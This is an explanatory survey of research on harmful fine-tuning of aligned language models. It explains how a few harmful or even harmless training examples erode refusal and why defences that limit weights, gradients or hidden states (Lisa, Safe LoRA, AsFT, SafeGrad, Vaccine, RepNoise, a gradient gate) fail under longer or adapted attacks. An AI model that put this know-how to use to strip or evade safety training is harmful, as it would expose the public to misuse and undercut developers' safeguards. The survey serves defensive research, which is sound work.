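# Why constraints on weights, gradients and representations fail to stop harmful fine-tuning of aligned language models

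## What harmful fine-tuning is and what a constraint on it restricts

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes an aligned language model comply with harmful requests. An aligned model is one that its developer has trained to be helpful and to refuse such requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. This refusal depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into an output text, so anyone who can change the weights can change the behaviour. Researchers have proposed many defences that let customers train a model for their own purposes but limit how its weights, gradients or internal activations may change. These limits often fail to prevent harmful fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about why.

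### From refusal training to fine-tuning

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests through training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, and then use preference optimisation, which makes the answers people prefer more probable. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with eight billion weights. After they trained it on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with an explicit refusal, the share of harmful test prompts it answered unsafely fell from 6.2% to zero.

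Later fine-tuning runs the same procedure on other examples. Each example is a prompt with a target answer, and the loss on it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target. If p is 0.5 the loss is about 0.7; if p is 0.01 it is about 4.6. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the whole task as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

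Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ₀ + Δθ)

Here θ₀ is the weights of the aligned model, uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ is the target answer. The formula is the same whatever the target contains. An aligned model gives harmful answers a low probability, so its loss on them is high, and training on harmful pairs lowers that loss. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call the average loss on harmful pairs the harmful loss and the same average over ordinary tasks the capability loss. An attacker wants to lower the harmful loss without raising the capability loss.

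A single weight matrix is enough to show the mechanics. Let W₀ have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It multiplies an input vector x and gives an output h = W₀x; the vector of activations that a whole layer produces for a token is that layer's hidden state, or representation. The matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a language model contains hundreds of such matrices. Parameter space has one dimension for each trainable number, so one complete setting of the weights is a point in it. The gradient G is the direction in that space along which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step the other way:

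W ← W − ηG

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. After each step, the training program computes the gradient at the new point. The sequence of points is the training path.

Full fine-tuning lets all 16.8 million numbers move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes W₀ and trains a correction to it:

h = W₀x + BAx

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 16, the two together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the aligned model. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as an ordinary matrix. Hu and colleagues developed LoRA to save memory, and found that an r of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Most experiments on harmful fine-tuning also use LoRA to save memory.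 LoRA limits the change to each matrix to rank r or less, but B and A can still grow in any direction that lowers the loss.

### The 2023 finding and how it stands now

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for under $0.20, which raised the share of test prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, five gradient steps on the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred examples raised it to 80.0%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised it. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, increased the share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

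The result for harmful data also holds on newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with LoRA on ten harmful examples raises the attack success rate against Google's Gemma-2-2B above 70% on three benchmarks, and that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fails in the same way.

The evidence on harmless data is less settled. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples and saw unsafe answers rise from 6.2% to 75.4% under full fine-tuning. Under LoRA, the rate was 2.4%, slightly below the starting point, and it reached 44.8% only with 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning also damaged the model more generally. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to guessing, after 5,000. The rise in unsafe answers therefore partly reflects general damage to the model, though at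 100 examples refusal suffered far more than knowledge did.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and chose the training settings by how well the models learned the task. Safety generally worsened in the first two passes over the data and then recovered. By the last pass, both eight-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model, with one billion weights, was more harmful on average. So harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal badly, but whether it does depends on the method, the amount of data and the model.

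### Who controls the training

A constraint is a rule about training, and how well it can be enforced depends on who runs the training. In a fine-tuning service, the provider runs it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer uploads a file of examples, and OpenAI updates the weights on its own machines, tests the resulting model in 13 safety categories, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft also screens the training data before the run starts, and Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models on similar terms.

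Such checks come before and after training. Filtering the data is a weak substitute for controlling the training itself, because harmless data can also erode refusal and filters miss harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool, for instance, flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used. During training, the provider computes every gradient and applies every update, so it can add a penalty to the loss or delete part of a gradient at each step, and the customer cannot switch that off. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting. The attacker submits a dataset that is 10% harmful and 90% ordinary, and the provider defends the model without reading the data.

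An open-weight release removes that control. In July 2026 Thinking Machines published the full weights of its Inkling model. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations can fine-tune such models and run them on their own infrastructure. Zloczower and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The defender can still try to choose starting weights from which harmful training works poorly, but cannot enforce any rule during the attacker's training.

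*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) gives two standards for a successful defense. Under strong resistance, the model's harmfulness stays below a threshold the defender has set, no matter how many training steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, the attacker needs at least a given number of steps to cross the threshold, and the defender hopes this is more than the attacker can or will take.

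Some products fall between the two settings. Tinker, a hosted service from Thinking Machines, gives customers control of the loss function and the training loop while the company's machines do the computing, according to VentureBeat. A customer could therefore delete a penalty in the loss function unless the company imposed it from its side. Inkling is available on Tinker and for download, so a customer who found a constraint on the service could train the published copy instead, since enforcement during training protects a model only while its weights stay private. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

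### Three quantities that a defence can limit

Lu and colleagues sort existing defences by what they restrict: weights, gradients or representations.

A constraint on weights usually takes the form of a penalty on the squared distance from the aligned model. Training then minimises

task loss(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The double bars denote length, so the penalty is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights, and λ scales it relative to the task loss. The penalty doesn't forbid any change outright, so training moves the weights further from θ₀ if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the scaled penalty. The penalty also depends only on distance from θ₀, not direction, so two models on opposite sides of θ₀ can have the same penalty.

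Constraints on gradients do depend on direction. If a model had only three weights, its parameter space would be like a room with axes pointing east, north and up. Two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle, as east and up do, which means that the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. A subspace contains every vector formed by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. East and north together form the floor, a two-dimensional subspace, while up alone forms a vertical line, a one-dimensional subspace. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies within it, like a shadow cast straight down on the floor.

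Now let the gradient be g = (3, 4, 12), and suppose a defender believes that vertical movement destroys refusal. The vertical line is then the guarded subspace. Writing u for the direction (0, 0, 1), the defence replaces g with

g′ = g − (g·u)u

The product g·u is 12, so g′ = (3, 4, 0). The step shrinks from length 13 to length 5 and now runs along the floor, where training continues. To guard a larger subspace, the defence subtracts one such term for each of a set of mutually orthogonal directions that span it. Guarding 100 directions in the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix leaves more than 16.7 million free, and the redundancy argument is that training can still reach harmful behaviour through those. One variant, SafeLoRA, projects the LoRA update only once, after training has finished.

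A constraint on representations leaves the weights free and penalises what they compute. The defender picks a set of K prompts, records the hidden states h₀ that the aligned model produces for them, and adds to the task loss

(λ/K) Σₓ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the hidden state of the model in training for the prompt x. Lu and colleagues use this form, with harmful requests as the prompts. For the single matrix and a single input x the penalty is λ‖(W − W₀)x‖², which is zero for every change to W that sends x to zero. In the room, if x points up, the matrix may change its response to anything pointing east or north at no cost. The penalty therefore relies on an assumption that holding the chosen inputs in place also holds the inputs an attacker will use.

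Each of the three formulas limits a quantity that the defender expects to change when refusal breaks down, rather than refusal itself. If that expectation is wrong, a model can satisfy the limit exactly and still answer harmful requests.

### How researchers score harm

Researchers test whether a model still refuses after fine-tuning by giving it a fixed set of harmful prompts and having a second model, the judge, grade its answers. The prompts, judges and grading scales differ between studies.

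| Work | Measure | Prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Mean score from 1 to 5, and the percentage of answers scored 5 | 330 instructions in 11 categories | GPT-4 |
| Guo and colleagues | Attack success rate: percentage judged unsafe | HEx-PHI, a benchmark from Qi and colleagues | GPT-4o mini |
| Lu and colleagues | Harmful score: percentage labelled harmful | 1,000 samples from the BeaverTails dataset | BeaverTails moderation model |
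| Zloczower and colleagues | Mean StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1 | 1,000 BeaverTails prompts | StrongREJECT judge |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Percentage harmful, and percentage that comply | 1,840 questions from four benchmarks | Llama Guard 3; SORRY-Bench evaluator |

These numbers are not comparable even after rescaling. After fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways. The mean score was 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 64.5% of the way up, while the harmfulness rate was 50.0%. The two differ because partly harmful answers count toward the mean but not the rate. StrongREJECT measures how useful an answer would be to someone who wanted the harm, so a StrongREJECT score of 0.5 and a harmful score of 50 can describe very different models.

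Judges also make mistakes, and fine-tuning makes these mistakes more likely. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. The choice of prompts can also reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that the randomness in how a model picks its words affects the results too. A comparison between a defended and an undefended model is credible when both were tested with the same prompts and the same judge, and when a separate test shows that both could still write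 a coherent answer.

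## The case for constraining weights, gradients or representations

A provider that sells fine-tuning wants its customers' training to succeed, but usually cannot tell which examples would break the model's refusals. Filters help only partly. For example, *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the BeaverTails moderation model classifies 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless. A provider can apply a constraint without identifying the harmful examples. If harmful training breaks refusal through a measurable change in weights, gradients or hidden states, and the model can learn ordinary tasks without that change, the provider can suppress the change with little effect on the customer's task.

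### Staying near the aligned weights

The oldest version of the idea comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while it trains on a new one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which ties each weight to its old value as if by a spring. A plain squared-distance penalty pulls equally on every weight, whereas elastic weight consolidation pulls harder on the weights that mattered more to the old task. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss as

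L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and Fᵢ is the importance of that weight. To estimate Fᵢ, the training program measures how steeply the log-probability of the old task's answers changes with weight i, then averages the square of that slope over a sample of examples. Moving a weight with F = 100 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with F = 1 by 1.

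If the old task is refusing harmful requests, the customer's training should mostly change weights that refusal barely uses. This assumes that such weights exist, and that each weight's importance, measured on the aligned model, stays accurate as training changes the model. The method was designed to prevent accidental forgetting, and its loss doesn't account for an attacker who picks data to reverse refusal.

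Huang and colleagues tested a version without the importance factors against harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B. The customer's task was to label sentences as positive or negative, and between 0 and 30% of the training data was harmful. The penalty lowered the average harmful score from 48.3 to 42.9, but it also reduced accuracy on the task from 95.3% to 18.2%, far below chance.

Their own method, Lisa, lets the anchor move. Training alternates between a phase on the provider's refusal examples and a phase on the customer's data, and each phase pays a penalty for moving away from the point where the previous phase ended:

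alignment phase: minimise f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

customer phase: minimise h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃ₜ₊₁‖²

Here f is the loss on the refusals and h is the loss on the customer's data. wₜ denotes the weights at the end of the last customer phase, w̃ₜ₊₁ denotes those at the end of the new alignment phase, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

Alignment steps use the provider's computing time, so Huang and colleagues allowed only 100 of them for every 900 customer steps. On data that was 10% harmful, alternating without the penalty lowered the harmful score only slightly, from 51.6 with no defence to 49.0. The weights moved far during each customer phase, and the researchers blamed this drift for the loss of refusal. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 40.2. The aligned model had scored about 34 before the customer's training, so Lisa prevented roughly two-thirds of the rise.

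An ablation supports the idea that distance matters. When Huang and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the refusal data, the average harmful score fell from 39.6 with full Lisa to 32.5, and task accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. The penalty therefore did most to limit harm, and the refusal data mainly allowed the model to learn its task. They also proved that, under standard assumptions, Lisa converges if ρ exceeds a bound on how fast the gradient can change. The gradients of the two losses cancel at the point it reaches, but a model there may still answer harmful requests.

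### Keeping updates in line with alignment

A distance penalty treats a step that weakens refusal like any other step of the same length. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, looked for a way to tell the two apart without any safety data. Developers of open-weight models often publish both a base model, which only continues text, and an aligned chat model made from it. For each weight matrix, Safe LoRA takes the difference

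V = W_aligned − W_base

and treats it as a record of what alignment changed. Once the customer's LoRA training is over, the method multiplies each update ΔW by a matrix built from V:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

If CΔW points in nearly the same direction as ΔW, the update is already consistent with alignment and the method keeps it. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW. Hsu and colleagues needed to replace the updates in only about 11% of layers on Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 35% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

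They explicitly assume that weight space is orderly enough for subtracting one model from the other to isolate something related to safety. But that difference, V, also contains everything else that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. C rescales each direction according to how strongly alignment changed the matrix there, so it isn't a strict projection, and some of the protection may come from simply shrinking the update.

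Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for five passes on 100 purely harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness from 1.06 to 4.66 on a judge's scale from 1 to 5. After Safe LoRA replaced the updates in every layer, harmfulness returned to 1.06. The attack success rate matched the original model's 3.03%, and the score for general quality was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the original. The method may have erased nearly everything the model had learned, which is the right outcome when the dataset contains nothing worth keeping.

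Fine-tuning on harmless data is a better test of whether Safe LoRA is selective. After training on Alpaca, the model gave no recognisable refusal to 86.7% of harmful prompts. Safe LoRA cut this to 6.7%, and general quality rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.62.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, object that editing selected layers after training can disrupt features that the layers learned together. They apply the constraint throughout training instead, by minimising

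task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

where C⊥ removes the part of the update that lies along the alignment direction and keeps the rest. Movement along the alignment direction is free, and movement orthogonal to it costs.

Yang and colleagues moved each model's weights in a straight line and recorded how far they could go before safety failed. Llama-2-7B tolerated a shift of 0.129 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, a thirteenfold difference. The ratio was 44 for Qwen-2-7B and 67 for Gemma-2-9B. They call this shape a narrow safety basin, meaning a long, steep-sided valley in which the model stays safe.

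The AsFT paper also reports that harmful updates are almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to orthogonal in a space with billions of dimensions. A more informative experiment reversed AsFT's penalty, so that it penalised movement along the alignment direction and left the rest free. Harmful scores stayed high at every penalty strength tested. However, the space orthogonal to a single direction, where AsFT normally penalises movement, contains nearly all of parameter space, so part of AsFT's success could come from limiting movement in general. Its accuracy suggests that it does more than limit movement indiscriminately. Averaged over harmful shares from 0 to 20% of the training data, accuracy on a news-classification task was 83.8% with AsFT and 83.3% without a defence. At a 20% share,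 the harmful score was 46.8 without a defence, 20.0 with Safe LoRA and 6.0 with AsFT.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SaLoRA, a 2025 variant of LoRA, as one of several methods that identify the weights critical to safety and keep them as constant as possible during fine-tuning.

### Removing the part of the gradient that opposes refusal

Yi and colleagues compute two gradients at each step, g_user from the customer's data and g_align from a small set of harmful prompts that the provider holds. They measure the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. With harmless customer data it was 0.02, so the two goals hardly interfered. With 25% harmful data it was −0.05, and with wholly harmful data −0.16. A defence of this kind needs the conflict to grow with the harmful share in this way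 if it is to avoid disrupting ordinary customers' fine-tuning.

If the product g_user·g_align is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient; otherwise it leaves that gradient as it is (g′ = g_user). In both cases it then adds the alignment gradient:

g′ = g_user − (g_user·g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

g_final = g′ + ρ g_align

Take a model with two weights, and let g_user = (4, −3) and g_align = (1, 2). Their product is 4 − 6 = −2, so a step against g_user would raise the alignment loss. The squared length of g_align is 5, which gives

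g′ = (4, −3) + (2/5)(1, 2) = (4.4, −2.2)

This vector is orthogonal to (1, 2), because their dot product is 4.4 − 4.4 = 0. With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (5.4, −0.2). At a learning rate of 0.01, the customer's original step would have raised the alignment loss by about 0.02. The new step lowers it by about 0.05 and reduces the customer's loss by 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the original step.

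The two gradients in this example have a cosine similarity of −0.18, close to the value Yi and colleagues measured on wholly harmful data. At this angle, the projection removes only about 3% of the harmful gradient's squared length, so the defence must also depend heavily on the alignment gradient it adds at every step.

The choice of alignment loss strongly affects the harmful score. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to produce one particular refusal. SafeGrad instead trains the model to match the original aligned model's probability for every possible next token, so each example carries far more information. With ten alignment examples, the harmful score was 31.5 under ordinary refusal training and 4.6 under the matching loss. But by one measure, memory multiplied by time, SafeGrad used nearly four times as much computing as undefended training.

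Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on datasets in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. As that share rose, the model's harmful score climbed from 34.9 to about 54 with no defense and from 13.1 to 44.5 with Lisa. With SafeGrad, it never exceeded 4.4.

The main results for the four methods, each from its own authors, come from similar attacks, in which about a tenth of the customer's data is harmful:

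| Method | Model | Training data | Passes | Harm, undefended | Harm, defended | Task score, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | Llama-2-7B | 5,000 examples, 10% harmful | 20 | 51.6 | 40.2 | 95.0 → 94.8 |
| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,100 examples, 9% harmful | 5 | 2.63 (judge, 1 to 5) | 1.30 (judge, 1 to 5) | 50.7 → 49.8 |
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 10 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 84.3 → 84.3 |
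| SafeGrad | Gemma-3-4B | 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 10 | 51.0 | 3.9 | 94.2 → 93.6 |

The task scores are accuracies, except for Safe LoRA's, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. In all four cases the score drops by less than one point. This is the strongest argument for these methods, because a provider could apply them to every customer and those with harmless data would hardly notice.

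### Building resistance in before release

Someone has to apply Lisa, AsFT and SafeGrad at every training step, and Safe LoRA after training. An attacker who has downloaded the weights will do neither, so other methods try to prepare the weights in advance.

Gradient routing is applied earliest, while the developer is still training the model. It masks gradients so that examples on a chosen topic update only a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete. Deleting that part is meant to remove the model's ability in that topic, so that later fine-tuning has less to recover.

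Booster works during alignment. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the method simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the progress that the step makes. In symbols, it minimises

L_align(θ) + λ[L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)]

where L_align is the ordinary alignment loss, L_h is the harmful loss, and θ′ is the weights after the simulated step. If that step would cut the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.4, the penalty is 0.6λ. Training then favours weights from which the same step would reach only, say, 3.9. The method assumes that if one harmful step makes little progress from the released weights, a real attack made of many steps will struggle too.

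Vaccine, from 2024, applies the same kind of rehearsal to representations. Its developers reasoned that harmful fine-tuning breaks refusal by shifting the model's hidden states, so they trained the model to refuse while those states were already off course. At each alignment step, the program looks for the disturbance δ, up to a fixed size ε, that does most damage to refusal, and then trains against it:

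minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_align(θ; h + δ)

Here h denotes the hidden states. T-Vaccine perturbs only some layers, chosen by the size of the gradient that harmful data produces in them. Both versions assume that an attack will not shift the hidden states much further than ε.

RepNoise, also from 2024, goes after what the hidden states contain. Rosati and colleagues designed it to meet the conditions they had set out in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Zloczower and colleagues summarise its loss as

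L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ)

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. The term R measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing R makes them more like noise. If those activations hold no structure that a harmful gradient can use, an attacker would have to teach the model the harmful material again.

Later comparisons show that these methods can help, though unevenly. Huang led the work on both Vaccine and Lisa, and the tests of Lisa included Vaccine. On data that was 10% harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 44.7 to 34.6 with 1,000 training examples but gave no benefit with 5,000. Combining the two defences worked better than using either alone. Across five proportions of harmful data, the harmful score averaged 46.9 with Vaccine, 39.6 with Lisa and 32.9 with both. A provider that controls both alignment and fine-tuning can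 use the two together.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses Booster and RepNoise as baselines in tests that fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples. On one benchmark, the attack succeeded on 74% of prompts against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B and on only 8% after RepNoise. On Qwen3-14B, RepNoise made almost no difference (53% against 55%). Booster cut the rate to 16% on Qwen but only to 62% on Llama. In three of its six settings, RepNoise left the model's output too damaged to score.

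### A gate inside the released model

*Gradient Immunity* proposes a compromise between a fine-tuning service and an open-weight release. The developer publishes most of the weights for anyone to train but protects one small component, for instance by encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring computation. This component, called the Unidirectional Safety Gate, sits after the last layer of the network. It lets information flow forward as usual but stops the gradient from flowing back when the input looks harmful.

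To build the gate, the developer collects the hidden states that harmful examples produce and finds the directions in which those states have almost no extent. A fixed matrix W picks out these directions. For any hidden state h, the gate computes

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, harmful ones lie close to the first axis, and W keeps only the second coordinate. The state (10, 0.5) then has r ≈ 0.05, and (6, 8) has r = 0.8. With τ = 0.1, the example behind the first state teaches the model nothing, and the example behind the second trains it normally.

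In the underlying design, a cubic layer multiplies each hidden state h by the number hWhᵀ. Every term in that layer's gradient contains a factor of hW, which is zero for harmful states, so those states produce no gradient there. An adapter then reverses the multiplication to keep the model's outputs the same. But hW can be exactly zero for only tens of harmful examples, because the hidden states of a larger set span every direction. The tested version therefore relies on the threshold instead.

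Huang and colleagues report that harmful fine-tuning did not change the attack success rate of defended models in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B with BeaverTails data, the rate stayed at 3.5%, while the undefended model reached 78%. However, the attacker trained on examples that the developer had already used to build the gate or set its threshold, so the gate blocked every one of them. Blocked examples produce no gradient to train on, so the score was almost certain to stay the same.

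The more informative evidence comes from examples outside the set used to build the gate. Harmful examples of the same kind tended to have lower ratios than safe ones, which gives the developer some room to set a threshold that blocks them. But the ratios overlap, so on BeaverTails the threshold that blocked all the harmful examples also blocked 21% of safe ones for Qwen3-14B and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B.

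### What the authors promise

These methods are meant to protect fine-tuning services against data that is mostly ordinary. The main tests of Lisa, AsFT and SafeGrad use data that is at most 30%, 20% and 25% harmful, respectively. That range covers a business whose chat logs contain some abuse, and an attacker who hides harmful examples in a plausible dataset. When all the data was harmful, the harmful score was 44.1 with Lisa and 52.6 without it. Yang and colleagues report that AsFT stayed effective when 60% of the data was harmful. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers might adapt to Safe LoRA because the method is public.

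Most of the claims are more modest when the attacker holds the weights. Huang and colleagues say that their gate can make an attack harder. They assume that the attacker has a single 80-gigabyte GPU and about 100 harmful examples, and does not try to remove, bypass or retrain the protected part. They also found that large enough updates can breach the gate once a few unfamiliar harmful examples get past it. This is weak resistance as Rosati and colleagues define it.

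RepNoise used the boldest wording in the title of its first version, which said that the method "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. The conference version called it a defence mechanism. Lisa drew the opposite conclusion from its tests of Vaccine. It argues that an attacker can break an aligned model, however robust, by putting more harmful material into the training data, so a provider also needs a defence that acts during fine-tuning.

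## The redundancy argument: three experiments

Defences that act during fine-tuning can also fail if training goes on long enough. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models. A language model has billions of weights, and many different settings of them produce the same behaviour. A constraint rules out only some of the settings that give harmful answers, so training reaches one of the others.

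A toy example shows why the number of weights would matter. Suppose a model has N weights, all starting at zero, and complies with harmful requests once their sum reaches 3. With N = 3, the nearest harmful setting is (1, 1, 1), at a distance of 1.73. If a defence freezes the first weight, training can still reach (0, 1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 2.12. If it freezes the first two, training can reach (0, 0, 3), at a distance of 3. With N = 10,000, each weight needs to move by only 0.0003, for a total distance of 3/√10,000 = 0.03. Freezing 100 of these weights increases that distance by half a percent.

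The toy model assumes that every weight contributes equally to harm. If harmful behaviour instead depended on a few weights or directions, a defence could constrain only those and leave the rest free to change. Lu and colleagues ran three experiments on a real model to test whether such a defence could work.

### Failure within ten passes

Lu and colleagues first observed how existing defences held up over a long training run. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 passes over 1,000 examples, of which 900 were sentences to label as positive or negative and 100 were harmful. With the existing defences, the model's harmful score rose above 30 within ten passes, and in some cases by the fifth. Ten passes are a little over 300 training steps, which is not unusual. Lu and colleagues use 20 passes in their standard runs, as the Lisa experiments did.

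A score of 30 means different things on different models. The Llama-2 model in the Lisa experiments scored above 30 before any customer had trained it, but Llama-3.1-8B starts much lower, so here a score of 30 reflects a substantial loss of refusal. Lu and colleagues compared Lisa, Vaccine and Booster but not Safe LoRA, AsFT or SafeGrad, so their observation doesn't cover every method that limits weights or gradients.

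Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, had already reported the same weakness in four defences: Huang's own Vaccine and Lisa, RepNoise, and LDIFS, which penalises changes in hidden states during fine-tuning. Harmful scores rose with the learning rate and the number of passes. After 20 passes over 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, Llama-2-7B scored 79.4 with no defence, 81.5 with Vaccine, 77.9 with RepNoise, 72.3 with LDIFS and 68.2 with Lisa. A provider can't avoid this by training less, because some customers' tasks need longer training or a higher learning rate to reach good accuracy. Zloczower and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness rose in all 72 of their defended runs.

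Huang and colleagues attribute the failures of Lisa and LDIFS to the model moving too far from its aligned state. As fine-tuning takes more or larger steps, the model drifts further until the penalty no longer keeps it close. If this explanation is right, a penalty that did keep the model close would protect it.

### Holding the distance fixed

Lu and colleagues tested this by training the model on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps while penalising its distance from the aligned weights. For comparison, they trained it on 500 sentiment examples with no penalty.

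Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful run, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the weights' distance from the aligned model went from 0.90 to 0.88. The sentiment run moved the weights by more than 2. A distance of 0.9 spread evenly over eight billion weights would change each by about 0.00001.

Nearly all of the distance had therefore built up while the model still gave few harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the weights then kept moving while staying roughly the same distance from the aligned model. Weights can move far in this way. Two points that lie 0.90 and 0.88 from the same centre are 1.26 apart if their directions from it are orthogonal, and 1.78 apart if the directions are opposite. Huang and colleagues may still be right that longer training carried Lisa's weights further away, but preventing that drift would not have been enough.

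The penalty was soft. At a distance of 0.9 it added less than 0.01 to the loss, whereas a token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. But a hard limit at 1 or 2 would also have allowed the harmful weights, which were at 0.88. Learning the sentiment task took the weights beyond 2, so a limit loose enough for that training also allows weights that answer harmful requests. This is the strongest conclusion the distance test supports, and it doesn't depend on how the provider enforces the limit.

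A smaller ball might still be safe, but Lu and colleagues report no results for a smaller radius. The sentiment run doesn't show that ordinary learning needs a distance of 2, because nothing in that run kept the weights from moving further than necessary. Perhaps a radius of 0.5 would allow the model to learn the customer's task and still exclude the harmful weights.

The indirect evidence on this is discouraging. In the Lisa experiments, a fixed distance penalty ruined accuracy on the customer's task and lowered the harmful score only slightly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that harmful updates to Llama-3.1-8B can be much smaller than those that ordinary harmful training produces. In attacks meant to evade a particular repair method, updates little more than a third as long left the model refusing at most 6% of harmful prompts. These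 lengths are averages over individual weight matrices, so they aren't comparable with Lu and colleagues' 0.88.

Earlier work seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four open models in random directions. Each model stayed as safe as the original up to a certain distance, beyond which its safety collapsed. They called the safe region a safety basin and reported that fine-tuning preserves safety if the weights stay inside it.

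The two results are compatible because a basin can be much narrower in some directions than in others. In a space with a million dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves the model only about 0.001 along any one chosen direction. Random steps can therefore go a long way without crossing an edge that is close in only a few directions, while harmful training follows the gradient towards such an edge. The AsFT paper measured a long, narrow basin, which is consistent with this explanation. To keep the model inside the basin, a distance limit would have to be no larger than the distance to the nearest edge.

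The distance test does not prove the redundancy argument's central claim that there are many harmful settings. It would have given the same numbers if there were only one, at a distance of 0.88.

### Training in random directions

To test for redundancy, Lu and colleagues restricted harmful training to small, randomly chosen parts of parameter space. They used a rank-one LoRA correction BA, in which A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. They drew A at random, froze it and trained only B. Freezing A prevented training from turning it towards whichever inputs help most. The frozen A reduces each input to a single number, and B determines the direction in which that number shifts the output.

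Eight runs of the attack, each with a different random choice of A, all ended with a harmful score above 65. The cosine similarity between any two updates was below 0.01 in absolute value, so the updates were almost orthogonal.
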